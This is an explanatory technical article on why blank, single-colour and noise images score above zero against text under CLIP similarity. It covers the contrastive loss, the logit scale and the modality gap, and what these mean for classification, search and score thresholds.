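# Blank and other degenerate images that score highly under CLIP similarity

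## How CLIP scores an image against a sentence

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI published in 2021 and that scores how well an image matches a sentence. A plain white canvas gets a clearly positive score for almost any prompt, even though it contains nothing that a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" describes.

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) compared a white canvas with 1,000 prompts, one for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It used a model from OpenCLIP, an openly available family with the same design as OpenAI's CLIP. The canvas scored 0.1763 on average, compared with 0.2668 for photographs that show the category. The canvas's score was about two thirds of the photographs' score, but that ratio doesn't measure how well the canvas matched the prompts, because CLIP's training gives the absolute size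 of the score no fixed meaning.

### From pixels and words to one number

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version, ViT-B/32. Its image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, runs these through 12 layers and outputs 512 numbers. Its text encoder splits a sentence into pieces from a vocabulary of about 49,000, runs these through 12 layers and also outputs 512 numbers.

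CLIP encodes the image and the sentence separately, so an image has the same embedding whatever sentence it is compared with. The image encoder produces an embedding of 512 numbers for every image, including a white canvas.

CLIP then scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. This is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image x with embedding g(x) and a caption c with embedding f(c), it is

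$$s(x,c)=\frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(c)\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they stand at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Stretching or shrinking either vector leaves the cosine unchanged, as *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out. This has a consequence for empty pictures. Even if the encoder produced a very short vector for an image with little in it, the scaling would lengthen that vector to 1, and the hint that the image held little would disappear from the score.

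In practice, CLIP similarities occupy only a small part of the range from −1 to 1. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value, and generally saw values from roughly zero to roughly 0.4. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) scored ten famous artworks against their own and each other's titles. The right titles scored between 0.27 and 0.33, and the wrong ones between 0.03 and 0.20. The two averages from Gupta and colleagues correspond to angles of about 74.5 degrees for the matching photographs and 80 degrees for the white canvas. Even when a photograph matches its caption well, their embeddings are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, because image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.

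### What the training rewards

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the contrastive training method, in which the model learns by telling right pairings from wrong ones.

Each training step starts with a batch of N image-caption pairs (OpenAI used 32,768). The encoders embed all the images and captions, and the cosine similarities between them fill a table with one row per image and one column per caption. The matched pairs lie on the diagonal, and training treats every other entry as a mismatch. With 32,768 pairs, the table has just over a billion entries, of which 32,768 count as matches. Nobody checks the assumption that each caption fits only its own image, and Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) concede in *Sigmoid Loss for Language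 Image Pre-Training* that it is usually noisy.

Next, CLIP multiplies every entry by the logit scale, a single number that it learns along with everything else. The scale began at about 14, the inverse of a "temperature" of 0.07, and OpenAI capped it at 100. The products are logits. A function called softmax turns a list of logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. CLIP applies softmax along every row, which gives each image a probability for every caption in the batch, and down every column, which gives each caption a probability for every image. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is small when the probabilities on the diagonal are close to 1:

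$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the unit-length embeddings of image i and its caption, and t is the logit scale. The left fraction comes from the rows and the right one from the columns.

A batch of three pairs, with invented similarities, is enough to see what this loss leaves open.

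| | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a plane" | "a photo of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Plane photograph | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Soup photograph | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

With a logit scale of 100, the first row becomes 27, 18 and 15, and softmax gives the right caption a probability of 99.987 percent. The first column becomes 27, 16 and 17, and the dog photograph gets 99.994 percent. Adding 0.5 to all nine similarities would raise the dog photograph's score with "a photo of a plane" to 0.68, which looks like a strong match, but would leave every probability unchanged. Subtracting 0.2 instead would make the scores of all the mismatched pairs negative, again with no effect on the loss. Adding a constant k to every similarity multiplies every exponential by e<sup>tk</sup>, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Kim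 and Kim (2025), in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning*, observe that in the wider family of losses to which CLIP's belongs, only the distance between the score of the right pair and the other scores matters.

The distance needed depends on the batch. Suppose that a matched pair scores 0.27 and all 32,767 wrong captions in its row score 0.18. Each wrong caption has a negligible effect, but together they leave the right caption a probability of only about 20 percent, so training can still gain a good deal by widening the gap. At a gap of 0.2, the right caption gets more than 99.99 percent, and training has little left to gain. This holds whether the scores are 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0. Real models happen to end up near 0.3 and 0.1. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives about 0.3 for matching pairs and about 0.1 for mismatched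 ones as typical of CLIP.

No term in the loss pulls a mismatched pair's score towards zero. Kim and Kim describe the ideal as 1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch, though no set of vectors can reach that once a batch holds more than two pairs. The mismatched images in a batch are mostly ordinary web pictures with their own captions, and a blank canvas appears only if the data happen to include one. Even then, the column half of the loss pushes the blank canvas's score down relative to the right photograph's, and this effect weakens once the gap is wide enough.

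SigLIP, a later model of the same family from Google DeepMind, comes closer to an absolute scale. Zhai and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The logit is now t times the cosine, plus a learned bias b, and a logit of zero means even odds. Adding a constant to every cosine does change this loss, unless b changes to compensate. But the cosine that gives even odds is −b/t, which depends on training (it starts at 1, with t at 10 and b at −10). Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, show that when t and b are both trainable, a rich class of different arrangements of the embeddings can drive the loss to zero. A raw cosine of 0.2 from SigLIP therefore can't be interpreted without knowing t and b. People who classify images with SigLIP typically apply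 a softmax over the candidate captions anyway, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, and this cancels the bias.

### Why 0.27 and 0.18 are far apart

In the white canvas experiment, a matching photograph scored about 0.27 and the canvas about 0.18. The documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP* code states that the released model returns cosine similarities "times 100", and *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 100 as the standard cap on this multiplier for CLIP. The scores therefore become 27 and 18, a difference of 9 logits. Since e to the power of 9 is about 8,100, a softmax over the two images favours the photograph by about 8,000 to 1.

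If the logit scale were at its starting value of about 14, the same two cosines would differ by 1.3 logits, for odds of less than 4 to 1. So how much a gap between two cosines changes the odds also depends on the logit scale.

Many of CLIP's classifications depend on differences in raw cosine similarity smaller than 0.09. In one example from OpenAI's documentation, the model compares a picture of a diagram with three labels and gives "a diagram" 99.3 percent and "a dog" 0.4 percent. Those percentages correspond to a raw cosine difference of about 0.055. Another example uses a small picture from CIFAR-100, a test set with 100 categories. The model gives "snake" 65 percent, "turtle" 12 percent and "crocodile", in fifth place, just under 2 percent. Compared with "snake", the raw cosine is less than 0.02 lower for "turtle" and less than 0.04 lower for "crocodile".

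### Three uses of the score

CLIP became known for zero-shot classification, which means choosing among texts for one image when the model has seen no labelled examples of the categories. The user writes a prompt for each category, compares them all with the image and takes the highest score. If an image scores 0.05 too high with every text, this doesn't affect the result, because the excess cancels in the softmax. But the probabilities add up to 1 even when the image is empty. If a blank canvas scored 0.19 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.16 with "a photo of a cat", and those were the only labels, the softmax would give "dog" about 95 percent. The classifier has no "none of these" option unless somebody writes a prompt for it.

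Image search reverses the comparison and chooses among images for one text, as does any contest between pictures for the same prompt. Only the order matters, so the logit scale has no effect, and neither does any tendency of the prompt to produce high or low scores. An image's own tendency to score high or low does affect the order, so a picture that scores 0.05 too high with every text moves up in every search.

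A blank image must outscore other images to rank highly in such a ranking, so a score above zero is not enough. Outscoring pictures of the right thing is much harder than outscoring pictures of the wrong thing, and evidence that a blank image does one is not evidence that it does the other. When Freiberger and colleagues scored artworks against the title of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, the nine wrong artworks scored between 0.08 and 0.20 and the right one scored 0.29. An image that scored 0.17 for that title would outrank seven of the nine wrong artworks but still score well below the Botticelli.

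The third use is to read the number itself as a grade. Hessel and colleagues' CLIPScore rates a caption by its rescaled cosine with the image, and data filters keep every pair that scores above some threshold. Others report 100 times the cosine. On that scale, *Modest-Align* (2025) finds that the scores of four image-text datasets are concentrated around 30, and eval-learn gives 20 to 35 as the typical range for its *CLIP Score*, a metric for checking whether image generators still follow their prompts. A grade involves no comparison with a second image or text, so nothing cancels, and a blank image that scores above zero gets credit for a match that does not exist.

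The score also depends on the query itself. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which covers searching driving scenes for test images, tried queries such as "road" and "sky" that apply to many of the pictures. The range of scores varied with the query and had little to do with how well the images matched it, so a fixed threshold would not work.

Scores also depend on the model, and according to eval-learn, its scores are comparable only between runs that use the same version of CLIP. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) shows how much scores can differ between models, though it tests six text encoders that compare sentences with each other, not CLIP. The six ranked sentence pairs almost equally well, judged against human ratings of similarity. Yet a threshold of 0.8 accepts 17.5 percent of the test pairs with one encoder and 84.5 percent with another. People rated 24.5 percent of the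 pairs that similar.

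## What scores blank, single-colour and noise images receive

The white canvas's average of 0.176 came from one model and one set of prompts. Gupta and colleagues also scored black canvases and images of dense random noise, and repeated the measurements with texts from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each. For each of 1,000 photographs, they averaged the embeddings of its captions and used the result as a single text.

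The table gives mean cosine similarities for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, which divides pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Image | ImageNet prompts | Flickr30k captions |
|---|---|---|
| White canvas | 0.176 | 0.177 |
| Black canvas | 0.189 | 0.182 |
| Dense noise | 0.156 | 0.099 |
| White canvas with random dots | 0.138 | 0.101 |
| Matching photograph | 0.267 | 0.340 |

All four degenerate images score above zero on average but well below matching photographs. The black canvas comes closest, scoring 0.078 below the photographs with the ImageNet prompts. At a logit scale of 100, this gap means odds of about 2,400 to 1 in favour of the photographs.

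Matching photographs score much higher with the Flickr30k captions than with the ImageNet prompts, probably because a caption written for one picture describes it more fully than "a photo of a" plus a category name. The flat canvases score about the same with both. The white canvas's score differs by less than 0.001, so it is 66 percent of a matching photograph's score with the ImageNet prompts but 52 percent with the Flickr30k captions.

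The baseline score also depends on the model. With OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, the white canvas averages 0.203 on ImageNet prompts and 0.200 on Flickr30k captions. Gupta and colleagues give no scores for matching photographs with this model, so it's unclear whether the gap between the canvas and matching photographs is smaller or all the scores are higher.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the white canvas with embeddings of photographs instead of texts, and the averages rose to 0.312 for ImageNet and 0.230 for Flickr30k. The increase doesn't show that the canvas resembles the photographs more than the prompts. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) plots image-text and image-image similarities as separate distributions and notes that CLIP's training supervises only image-text similarity. A fair baseline for 0.312 would be the similarity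 between photographs of unrelated things in the same model, which Gupta and colleagues don't report.

DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, scores blank and noise images just below zero, without the positive baseline seen in CLIP. It has no text encoder, so Gupta and colleagues compared its image embeddings with the average embedding of 50 photographs from each ImageNet category. The white canvas scored −0.036, the black canvas −0.015 and dense noise −0.002, while photographs of the right category scored 0.580. Smaller and larger versions of DINOv3 also scored the white canvas just below zero. But DINOv3 and CLIP differ both in their training and in what the images are compared with, so these results don't identify the cause of the lower scores.

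### Random dots lower the score

The dotted canvas in the table started as a white one. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, three per pixel. For each prompt, Gupta and colleagues changed less than 0.3 percent of these values on average, or a little over 400, choosing both the positions and the new values at random. A person still sees a white canvas with a few coloured specks.

The specks lower the canvas's average score by 0.038 on ImageNet prompts and 0.076 on Flickr30k captions. In a softmax between the two images at a logit scale of 100, those gaps would favour the clean canvas by about 44 to 1 and 2,000 to 1. On ImageNet prompts, the canvas with specks also scores lower than dense noise. So in this model a blank image scores higher than meaningless clutter. Single-pixel specks are not much like pen strokes, though, so a bad drawing might lose more or less than this.

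The dots served as a control for fooling images, in which a search optimises the edits. Gupta and colleagues assigned each dotted canvas a prompt and ranked that prompt's cosine with the canvas against those of the other 999 prompts. The assigned prompt's average rank was 499, and it came first in 0.1 percent of cases, as expected by chance. A cosine of 0.138 with "a photo of a dog" is therefore no evidence of a dog, because about half of the other prompts score higher with the same image.

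### Against pictures of the wrong thing

It is harder to say whether a blank canvas outscores a photograph of something else, because Gupta and colleagues report no baseline for mismatched photographs, such as the average score of dog photographs with "a photo of a plane". They could have calculated one from the photographs and prompts they already had.

Other papers' scores for mismatched pairs vary widely because "mismatched" can mean several things. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* gives a typical value of about 0.1, well below the white canvas's 0.176. In *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026), which covers synthetic pictures of dangers at road works, 22,200 mismatched pairs averaged 0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.044, and 300 matched pairs averaged 0.243. If those numbers carried over to Gupta and colleagues'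 model, the white canvas would outscore roughly half of the mismatched pairs. But all the pictures belong to one subject, so a text written for one picture may still describe much of another.

A text can also be wrong in only one detail. *FINEMATCH* (2024) is a test set of captions that get some aspect of their image wrong, and their average score is between 0.30 and 0.35 in each of its three data sources. CLIP usually gives correct captions scores in this range, and no plain canvas scores nearly as high. A white canvas therefore probably scores higher than photographs of unrelated things and about as high as wrong pictures from the right subject area, though each of these comparisons may mix scores from different models.

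The artwork test by Freiberger and colleagues avoids that problem because one model scored a random noise image alongside the ten paintings. Each title matches only one of the paintings.

| Title | Right painting | Best wrong painting | Noise | Noise against the nine wrong paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mona Lisa* | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.18 | beats 6, ties with 3 |
| *The Last Supper* | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 | beats 3, ties with 1 |
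| *The Starry Night* | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | beats 8, ties with 1 |
| *The Scream* | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.14 | beats 6, ties with 2 |
| *Guernica* | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 | beats 6, ties with 3 |
| *The Kiss* | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.15 | beats 9 |
| *Girl with a Pearl Earring* | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 | beats 5 |
| *The Birth of Venus* | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.13 | beats 4, ties with 2 |
| *Las Meninas* | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | beats 2, ties with 2 |
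| *Creation of Adam* | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 | beats 5, ties with 1 |

The noise image beats all nine wrong paintings only for *The Kiss*. For three other titles, it ties with the best wrong painting at two decimal places. Across the table, it wins 54 of the 90 comparisons with wrong paintings, ties 15 and loses 21. Its average score is 0.14, compared with 0.12 for the wrong paintings. It always scores at least 0.12 below the right painting, with the smallest gap for *The Starry Night*.

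The noise image clearly wins on *The Kiss* because the competing images score poorly with that title. Its score of 0.15 is close to its average over all ten titles, but the wrong paintings average only about 0.08 with this one, and *Guernica* scores 0.03. An image that gets a middling score with every text will come top whenever all the others score badly.

Freiberger and colleagues also included the caption "Random noise image". With this caption, the noise image scored 0.28 and the paintings scored between 0.12 and 0.18. The noise image's score was as high as several of the paintings' scores with their own titles. CLIP can match noise to a description of noise, so the image is degenerate only in relation to the other ten texts, which describe nothing in it. The test used one noise image and ten very famous paintings, so the count of 54 wins is an illustration and can't be used to estimate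 how often noise beats ordinary photographs.

### A single colour is not free of content

Even a blank image has a colour, and CLIP associates colours with words. Comet's tutorial *Using CLIP and Gradio to assess similarity* compares the prompt "A glass of lemonade" with flat colours ranging from yellow to pink. Bright yellow scores highest, but some pinks also score very well, perhaps because lemonade can be pink.

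In the board game *Hues and Cues*, players choose the colour that best fits a word from a board of 480 colours. In a paper also called *Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2025) turned each colour into a flat image, used CLIP to score every image against 34 words, and compared the five highest-scoring colours for each word with the choices of six people. For 25 words, including "banana", "blood" and "grass", a statistical test found no significant difference between CLIP and the people. The test could easily have missed moderate disagreements because it used only six people and a strict significance threshold.

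A year later, a larger version, *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026), tested 162 CLIP-family models on 100 words and collected answers from 316 people with normal colour vision. The most frequent choices of people and models were neighbouring oranges for "pumpkin" and neighbouring pinks for "Barbie". For such words, a single-colour image in a matching colour is relevant to the prompt, so part of its score is justified.

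Other words had a different result. People most often chose red for "apple", green for "toad" and yellow for "thunderbolt", but for all three the models most often gave the highest score to the same flat greyish-blue image, the least colourful of the 480 squares on the board. The 2026 study interprets this as a default when a model has no strong association.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested how the models respond to text that suggests no colour, using 16 meaningless prompts: numbers, function words such as "the", invented words such as "Glimborp", and random strings of characters. According to the study's summary table, 45 of the 162 models mostly chose the greyish square, 73 showed no consistent preference, and 44 repeatedly chose one strong colour. The study's main text divides the models into four groups and counts 42 percent as biased towards some colour, compared with 27 percent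 in the table, so the exact share is uncertain. One model favoured green for all four kinds of meaningless text, so it would appear to associate the Hulk with green even if it had learned nothing about him.

The two board-game studies show which colour best matches a word, but not by how much, so their results can't be compared with the white canvas's score of 0.176. They do suggest that the white canvas's score depends on what the prompt describes. White may fit "a photo of snow" better than "a photo of a crow", for example, but the averages over 1,000 prompts don't show such differences.

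### The label a blank image gets

Small differences in cosine similarity matter in zero-shot classification because a blank image gets the label with the highest cosine, even if that cosine is only 0.18. *CLIPure* (2025) averages the text embeddings of 80 phrasings for each category, such as "a good photo of a dog", to make the labels more stable, but this does not set a minimum score for assigning a label.

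How confident the label looks depends on the number of alternatives. Suppose that a blank image has the same cosine with every label except one, and a slightly higher cosine with that one. At a logit scale of 100, the softmax gives the leading label these probabilities:

| Lead in cosine similarity | 2 labels | 10 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.03 | 95% | 69% | 2% |
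| 0.05 | 99.3% | 94% | 13% |
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

The label is the same across each row. With two labels, a lead of 0.05 looks like near certainty, although the noise image's scores for *Mona Lisa* and *Las Meninas* differ by more than that, and it depicts neither painting. With 1,000 labels, the same lead gives a probability of 13 percent, which a user might recognise as a guess.

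*Exploiting the relationship between visual and textual features in social networks* (2021) sorts social media pictures by CLIP's most probable category, however low its probability. A manual check of 100 pictures from each of the ten most frequent categories found that accuracy varied greatly by category. Because there is no threshold, a blank picture would also be assigned to a category and counted there.

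There appears to be no published record of which labels CLIP gives to blank images. Gupta and colleagues report the plain canvases' average scores with the 1,000 ImageNet prompts, but not which prompt scores highest. With a given model and list of prompts, every pure white canvas would receive the same label, since the canvases are identical once they have the same size. Scanned blank pages or failed renders would vary slightly and could receive several different labels.

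CLIP predicts some categories far more often than others, even for real photographs. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found this bias on ImageNet. CLIP usually confused the categories it predicted least often with similar ones, and many frequently predicted categories had low accuracy. The study attributes most of the bias to photographs of different categories having similar embeddings. That explanation doesn't directly apply to an image that belongs to no category, so it offers little help in predicting how CLIP would label a blank canvas.

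### Meaningless text

Meaningless text also gets positive scores, because the text encoder produces an embedding for any string of characters. Wang, Shen and Lim (2023) came across this in *RePrompt* while using CLIP to check whether generated pictures expressed the right emotion. In one comparison between texts, the string `#%@)%I` had a similarity of 0.8869 with "dog", slightly above the 0.8832 between "animal" and "dog". Both numbers are far higher than any image-text score mentioned so far, which is normal when CLIP compares two texts.

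Wang and colleagues' other example is a picture generated from a sentence about a parent who is happy that the children have a day off school. The sentence's emotion label, "joyful", scored 0.1795 with the picture, lower than a string of punctuation marks, which scored 0.1826. The whole sentence scored higher than both, at 0.2068. They recommend a spelling check to keep such strings out, and found none in their own data. They give only these two examples, with margins below 0.004, so it's unclear how often junk text outscores a sensible word.

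### The evidence for each claim

The table covers images that nobody has optimised for a high score.

| Claim | Evidence | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A degenerate image scores above zero | In tests by Gupta and colleagues, blank, noisy and dotted images average 0.10 to 0.20. In the artwork test by Freiberger and colleagues, noise scores 0.12 to 0.18 with the ten titles. | Well supported for averages, across several CLIP models |
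| It beats mismatched images | Noise wins 54 of 90 comparisons with wrong paintings and ties 15, but beats all nine for only one title. For blank canvases, there are only rough comparisons with mismatched scores from other studies. | Often true of noise in one small test; plausible but unmeasured for blank canvases |
| It beats matching images | Blank, noisy and dotted images average at least 0.078 less than matching photographs. Noise loses to the right painting for all ten titles. | False on average for the photographs, and false for every title in the artwork test |

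## Why the shared space gives irrelevant images a positive score

CLIP's text embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, whatever the texts describe. The embedding of a white canvas has a small positive component in that direction, so the canvas gets a positive score with almost every prompt. This component is larger for some images than for others, which is why white canvases, black canvases and noise have different average scores.

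### Embeddings crowd into narrow regions

If CLIP spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, two unrelated ones would usually be close to perpendicular, and mismatched pairs would score about zero on average. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the spread is far from even. They used 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a standard research collection, and measured the cosine similarity between every two photographs and between every two captions. The average was 0.47 for photographs and 0.51 for captions, and even the lowest values, 0.05 and 0.01, were positive. Each set of embeddings therefore occupies a narrow cone, with its centroid well away from the origin.

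These cones exist before training. Liang and colleagues found that they are even narrower in networks with random weights. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, pairs of images had an average cosine of 0.99. The cones also appeared when random noise replaced the real pictures and texts. Liang and colleagues traced the effect to the non-linear functions between a network's layers. Small random networks without these functions showed little of the effect, but with the sigmoid, a common non-linear function, the average cosine reached 0.99 after two layers. They also proved that a wide random layer with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, very probably brings two vectors closer in direction, unless they are already very close.

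The direction of the cone depends on the random starting weights. Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times and got 25 separate cones from the same data. CLIP's image and text encoders therefore start with cones in different places, and training doesn't bring them together. In the trained model, the image and text centroids are 0.82 apart. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that two of the 512 numbers in an embedding are enough to tell every MS-COCO photograph from every caption.

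These figures are enough to estimate what an average mismatched pair scores. For a large set of unit-length vectors, the average cosine between members is almost exactly the squared length of the centroid. The average cosine between all the photographs and all the captions is the dot product of the two centroids, which follows from the distance between them:

$$\lVert m_{\text{image}}-m_{\text{text}}\rVert^2=\lVert m_{\text{image}}\rVert^2+\lVert m_{\text{text}}\rVert^2-2\,m_{\text{image}}\cdot m_{\text{text}}$$

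Substituting 0.82² on the left and 0.47 + 0.51 for the two squared lengths gives a dot product of about 0.15. Nearly all of the 25 million possible pairs are mismatched, so a typical mismatched pair scores about 0.15. This assumes that the cone measurements and the gap measurement describe the same embeddings. Levi and Gilboa's figures support the assumption. They measured the ratio of each centroid's distance from the origin to the spread of the embeddings around it, and their values (0.94 for images and 1.03 for texts) also imply average cosines of about 0.47 and 0.51.

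The scores are therefore positive because the two centroids are about 72 degrees apart, less than a right angle, and not because of the modality gap. If the centroids kept their lengths but moved further apart, the average mismatched score would fall, reaching zero at a distance of about 0.99.

### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to both random initialisation and the contrastive loss. To test the effect of the loss, they moved all the image embeddings and all the text embeddings towards each other, scaled them back to length 1 and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's logit scale of 100, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At lower logit scales this increase gradually disappeared, and closing the gap reduced the loss.

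A simulation with six image-text pairs on a three-dimensional sphere reproduced the resistance only when two of the images were closer to each other's texts than to their own. Such mismatches are common in web data, where captions can be wrong or fit several pictures.

Liang and colleagues also trained two CLIP models from scratch on MS-COCO. One started from the usual random initialization, with a gap of 1.19, and ended with a gap of 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75. The loss can therefore create a gap by itself, and the usual initialization makes the final gap larger.

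The model with a gap of 1.30 also shows that a model need not have a clearly positive baseline. A centroid of unit vectors can't be longer than 1, so this model's average mismatched score is at most about 0.16. If its centroids were as long as those of OpenAI's CLIP, the average would be about −0.35.

Later work has questioned how much the starting position matters. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a training run designed to remove the causes proposed in earlier studies, including separate starting cones. A gap still remained at the end of training. The paper proposes the name "contrastive gap" because the gap appears to come from the training method rather than the difference between pictures and words.

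Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders on images alone, without text. The encoders started with identical weights, and each training pair consisted of two altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, equivalent to CLIP's logit scale of 100, the centroids of the two encoders' embeddings ended up 0.75 apart. At 0.09, a logit scale of about 11, they were only 0.07 apart.

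Temperature also changed the scores. At the lowest temperature, mismatched pairs scored well above zero and matched pairs scored well below 1. At high temperatures, mismatched pairs averaged about zero and matched pairs came close to 1. A low temperature (a high logit scale) can therefore produce both a gap and a positive baseline, at least in small networks trained on digits.

Mager and colleagues explain this by how heavily the loss penalizes mistakes. When a wrong caption scores higher than the right one, the loss is roughly the difference between the two scores multiplied by the logit scale, so at a scale of 100 even a small mistake produces a large loss. If the model can't avoid some mistakes, it can reduce the loss from them by squeezing all the similarities towards their average, which keeps the captions in the same order. Seen from any one image, the captions then form a tight cluster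 some distance away.

They also fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with a modified loss that sometimes contrasts images with other images and texts with other texts. With a small share of such pairs, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.12, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 51.9 to 54.0 percent. Raising the temperature to 0.7 closed the gap almost completely but cut accuracy to 15.5 percent. CLIP evidently doesn't need a large gap to classify well, though the high logit scale that produces one is useful.

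*ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a paper on a Vietnamese image-text model, cites an analysis of training dynamics that attributes the modality gap to mismatched pairs and the learnable temperature. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other suggested causes, including insufficient training and an imbalance of information between images and captions.

Levi and Gilboa suggest that the gap may be useful because an ordinary photograph can have an unusual caption, and separate regions for images and text let CLIP place each at a suitable distance from the centroid of its region. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026), by contrast, offers a proof that the gap makes models less robust. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap does not have the same effect on every task.

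The effect of model size is also unclear. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, based on models trained on CC12M, a public set of about 12 million image-text pairs. But the caption of its graph describes a U-shaped curve as the text encoder grows.

The experimental results are most consistent on the role of the logit scale, but it's still unclear how much the initialisation and the data add. None of these accounts distinguishes a white canvas from a photograph, because the gap they explain is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

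### Splitting a score into a shared and a specific part

Comparing single images requires splitting each score in two. Let v be an image's embedding and t a prompt's embedding, both of length 1, and let m be the text centroid, the average of all the prompts' embeddings. Each prompt is then the centroid plus whatever distinguishes that prompt from the average, so t = m + e, and the score becomes

$$v\cdot t=v\cdot m+v\cdot e$$

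The shared part, v·m, is the same for every prompt. The specific part, v·e, depends on how well the image fits the given prompt. A photograph of a dog should have a large specific part with "a photo of a dog" and a small or negative one with "a photo of a plane". A blank image has little that could fit one prompt better than another, but it can still have a large shared part.

When an image's scores are averaged over all the prompts, the specific parts cancel because the e vectors add up to zero, so the average score equals v·m. The averages that Gupta and colleagues report for degenerate images are therefore direct measurements of v·m. These values depend on the texts as well as the image, which is why dense noise scores lower with the Flickr30k captions than with the ImageNet prompts.

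A constructed example, with invented numbers chosen to resemble real scores, shows how the two parts can place a blank image's score between those of matching and mismatched photographs. In this example, each text embedding is 0.6 times a unit vector shared by all texts plus 0.8 times a unit vector of its own, and all these unit vectors are perpendicular to each other. Each embedding has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. With many texts, the average of their own vectors is close to zero, so the centroid is very nearly 0.6 times the shared vector.

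A photograph's embedding has a component of 0.2 along the shared direction and 0.2 along its subject's direction. The remaining component, about 0.96, lies in directions that no text uses, which is consistent with the modality gap. A blank image has a component of 0.3 along the shared direction and none along any subject's direction, and the rest of its embedding also lies in directions that no text uses.

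| Image | From the shared direction | From the prompt's own direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photograph | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Photograph of something else | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Blank image | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The blank image fits the prompt no better than the photographs of the wrong thing do, but it scores higher than all of them because its embedding is about 6 degrees closer to the shared direction. It still scores 0.10 lower than the matching photograph.

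Removing the shared direction from the texts gives the matching photograph a score of 0.16 and the other two images a score of zero. Centring, a correction based on this idea, subtracts the average embedding before comparing.

In this example, a blank image with a component of more than about 0.47 along the shared direction would score above 0.28 for every prompt, enough to beat matching photographs. Ordinary blank images haven't come close to this in measurements so far.

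### Why some images lean further than others

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the white canvas scores higher than dense noise with both sets of texts. If the gap added the same amount to every image, the two would tie on average. The difference must come from v·m, because averaging over the prompts removes everything else. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't explain why the encoder gives white a larger shared part than noise.

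The claim that a degenerate image has only a small specific part is easier to test. If it is true, the image's scores should vary little from one prompt to the next. In Freiberger and colleagues' artwork test, the noise image's scores with the ten titles cover a much narrower range than the wrong paintings' scores. This fits the claim, although the paintings' range pools ten different images and would be wider for that reason alone. For flat colours the specific part can't be zero, because CLIP matches colours with words such as "banana" and "blood" much as people do.

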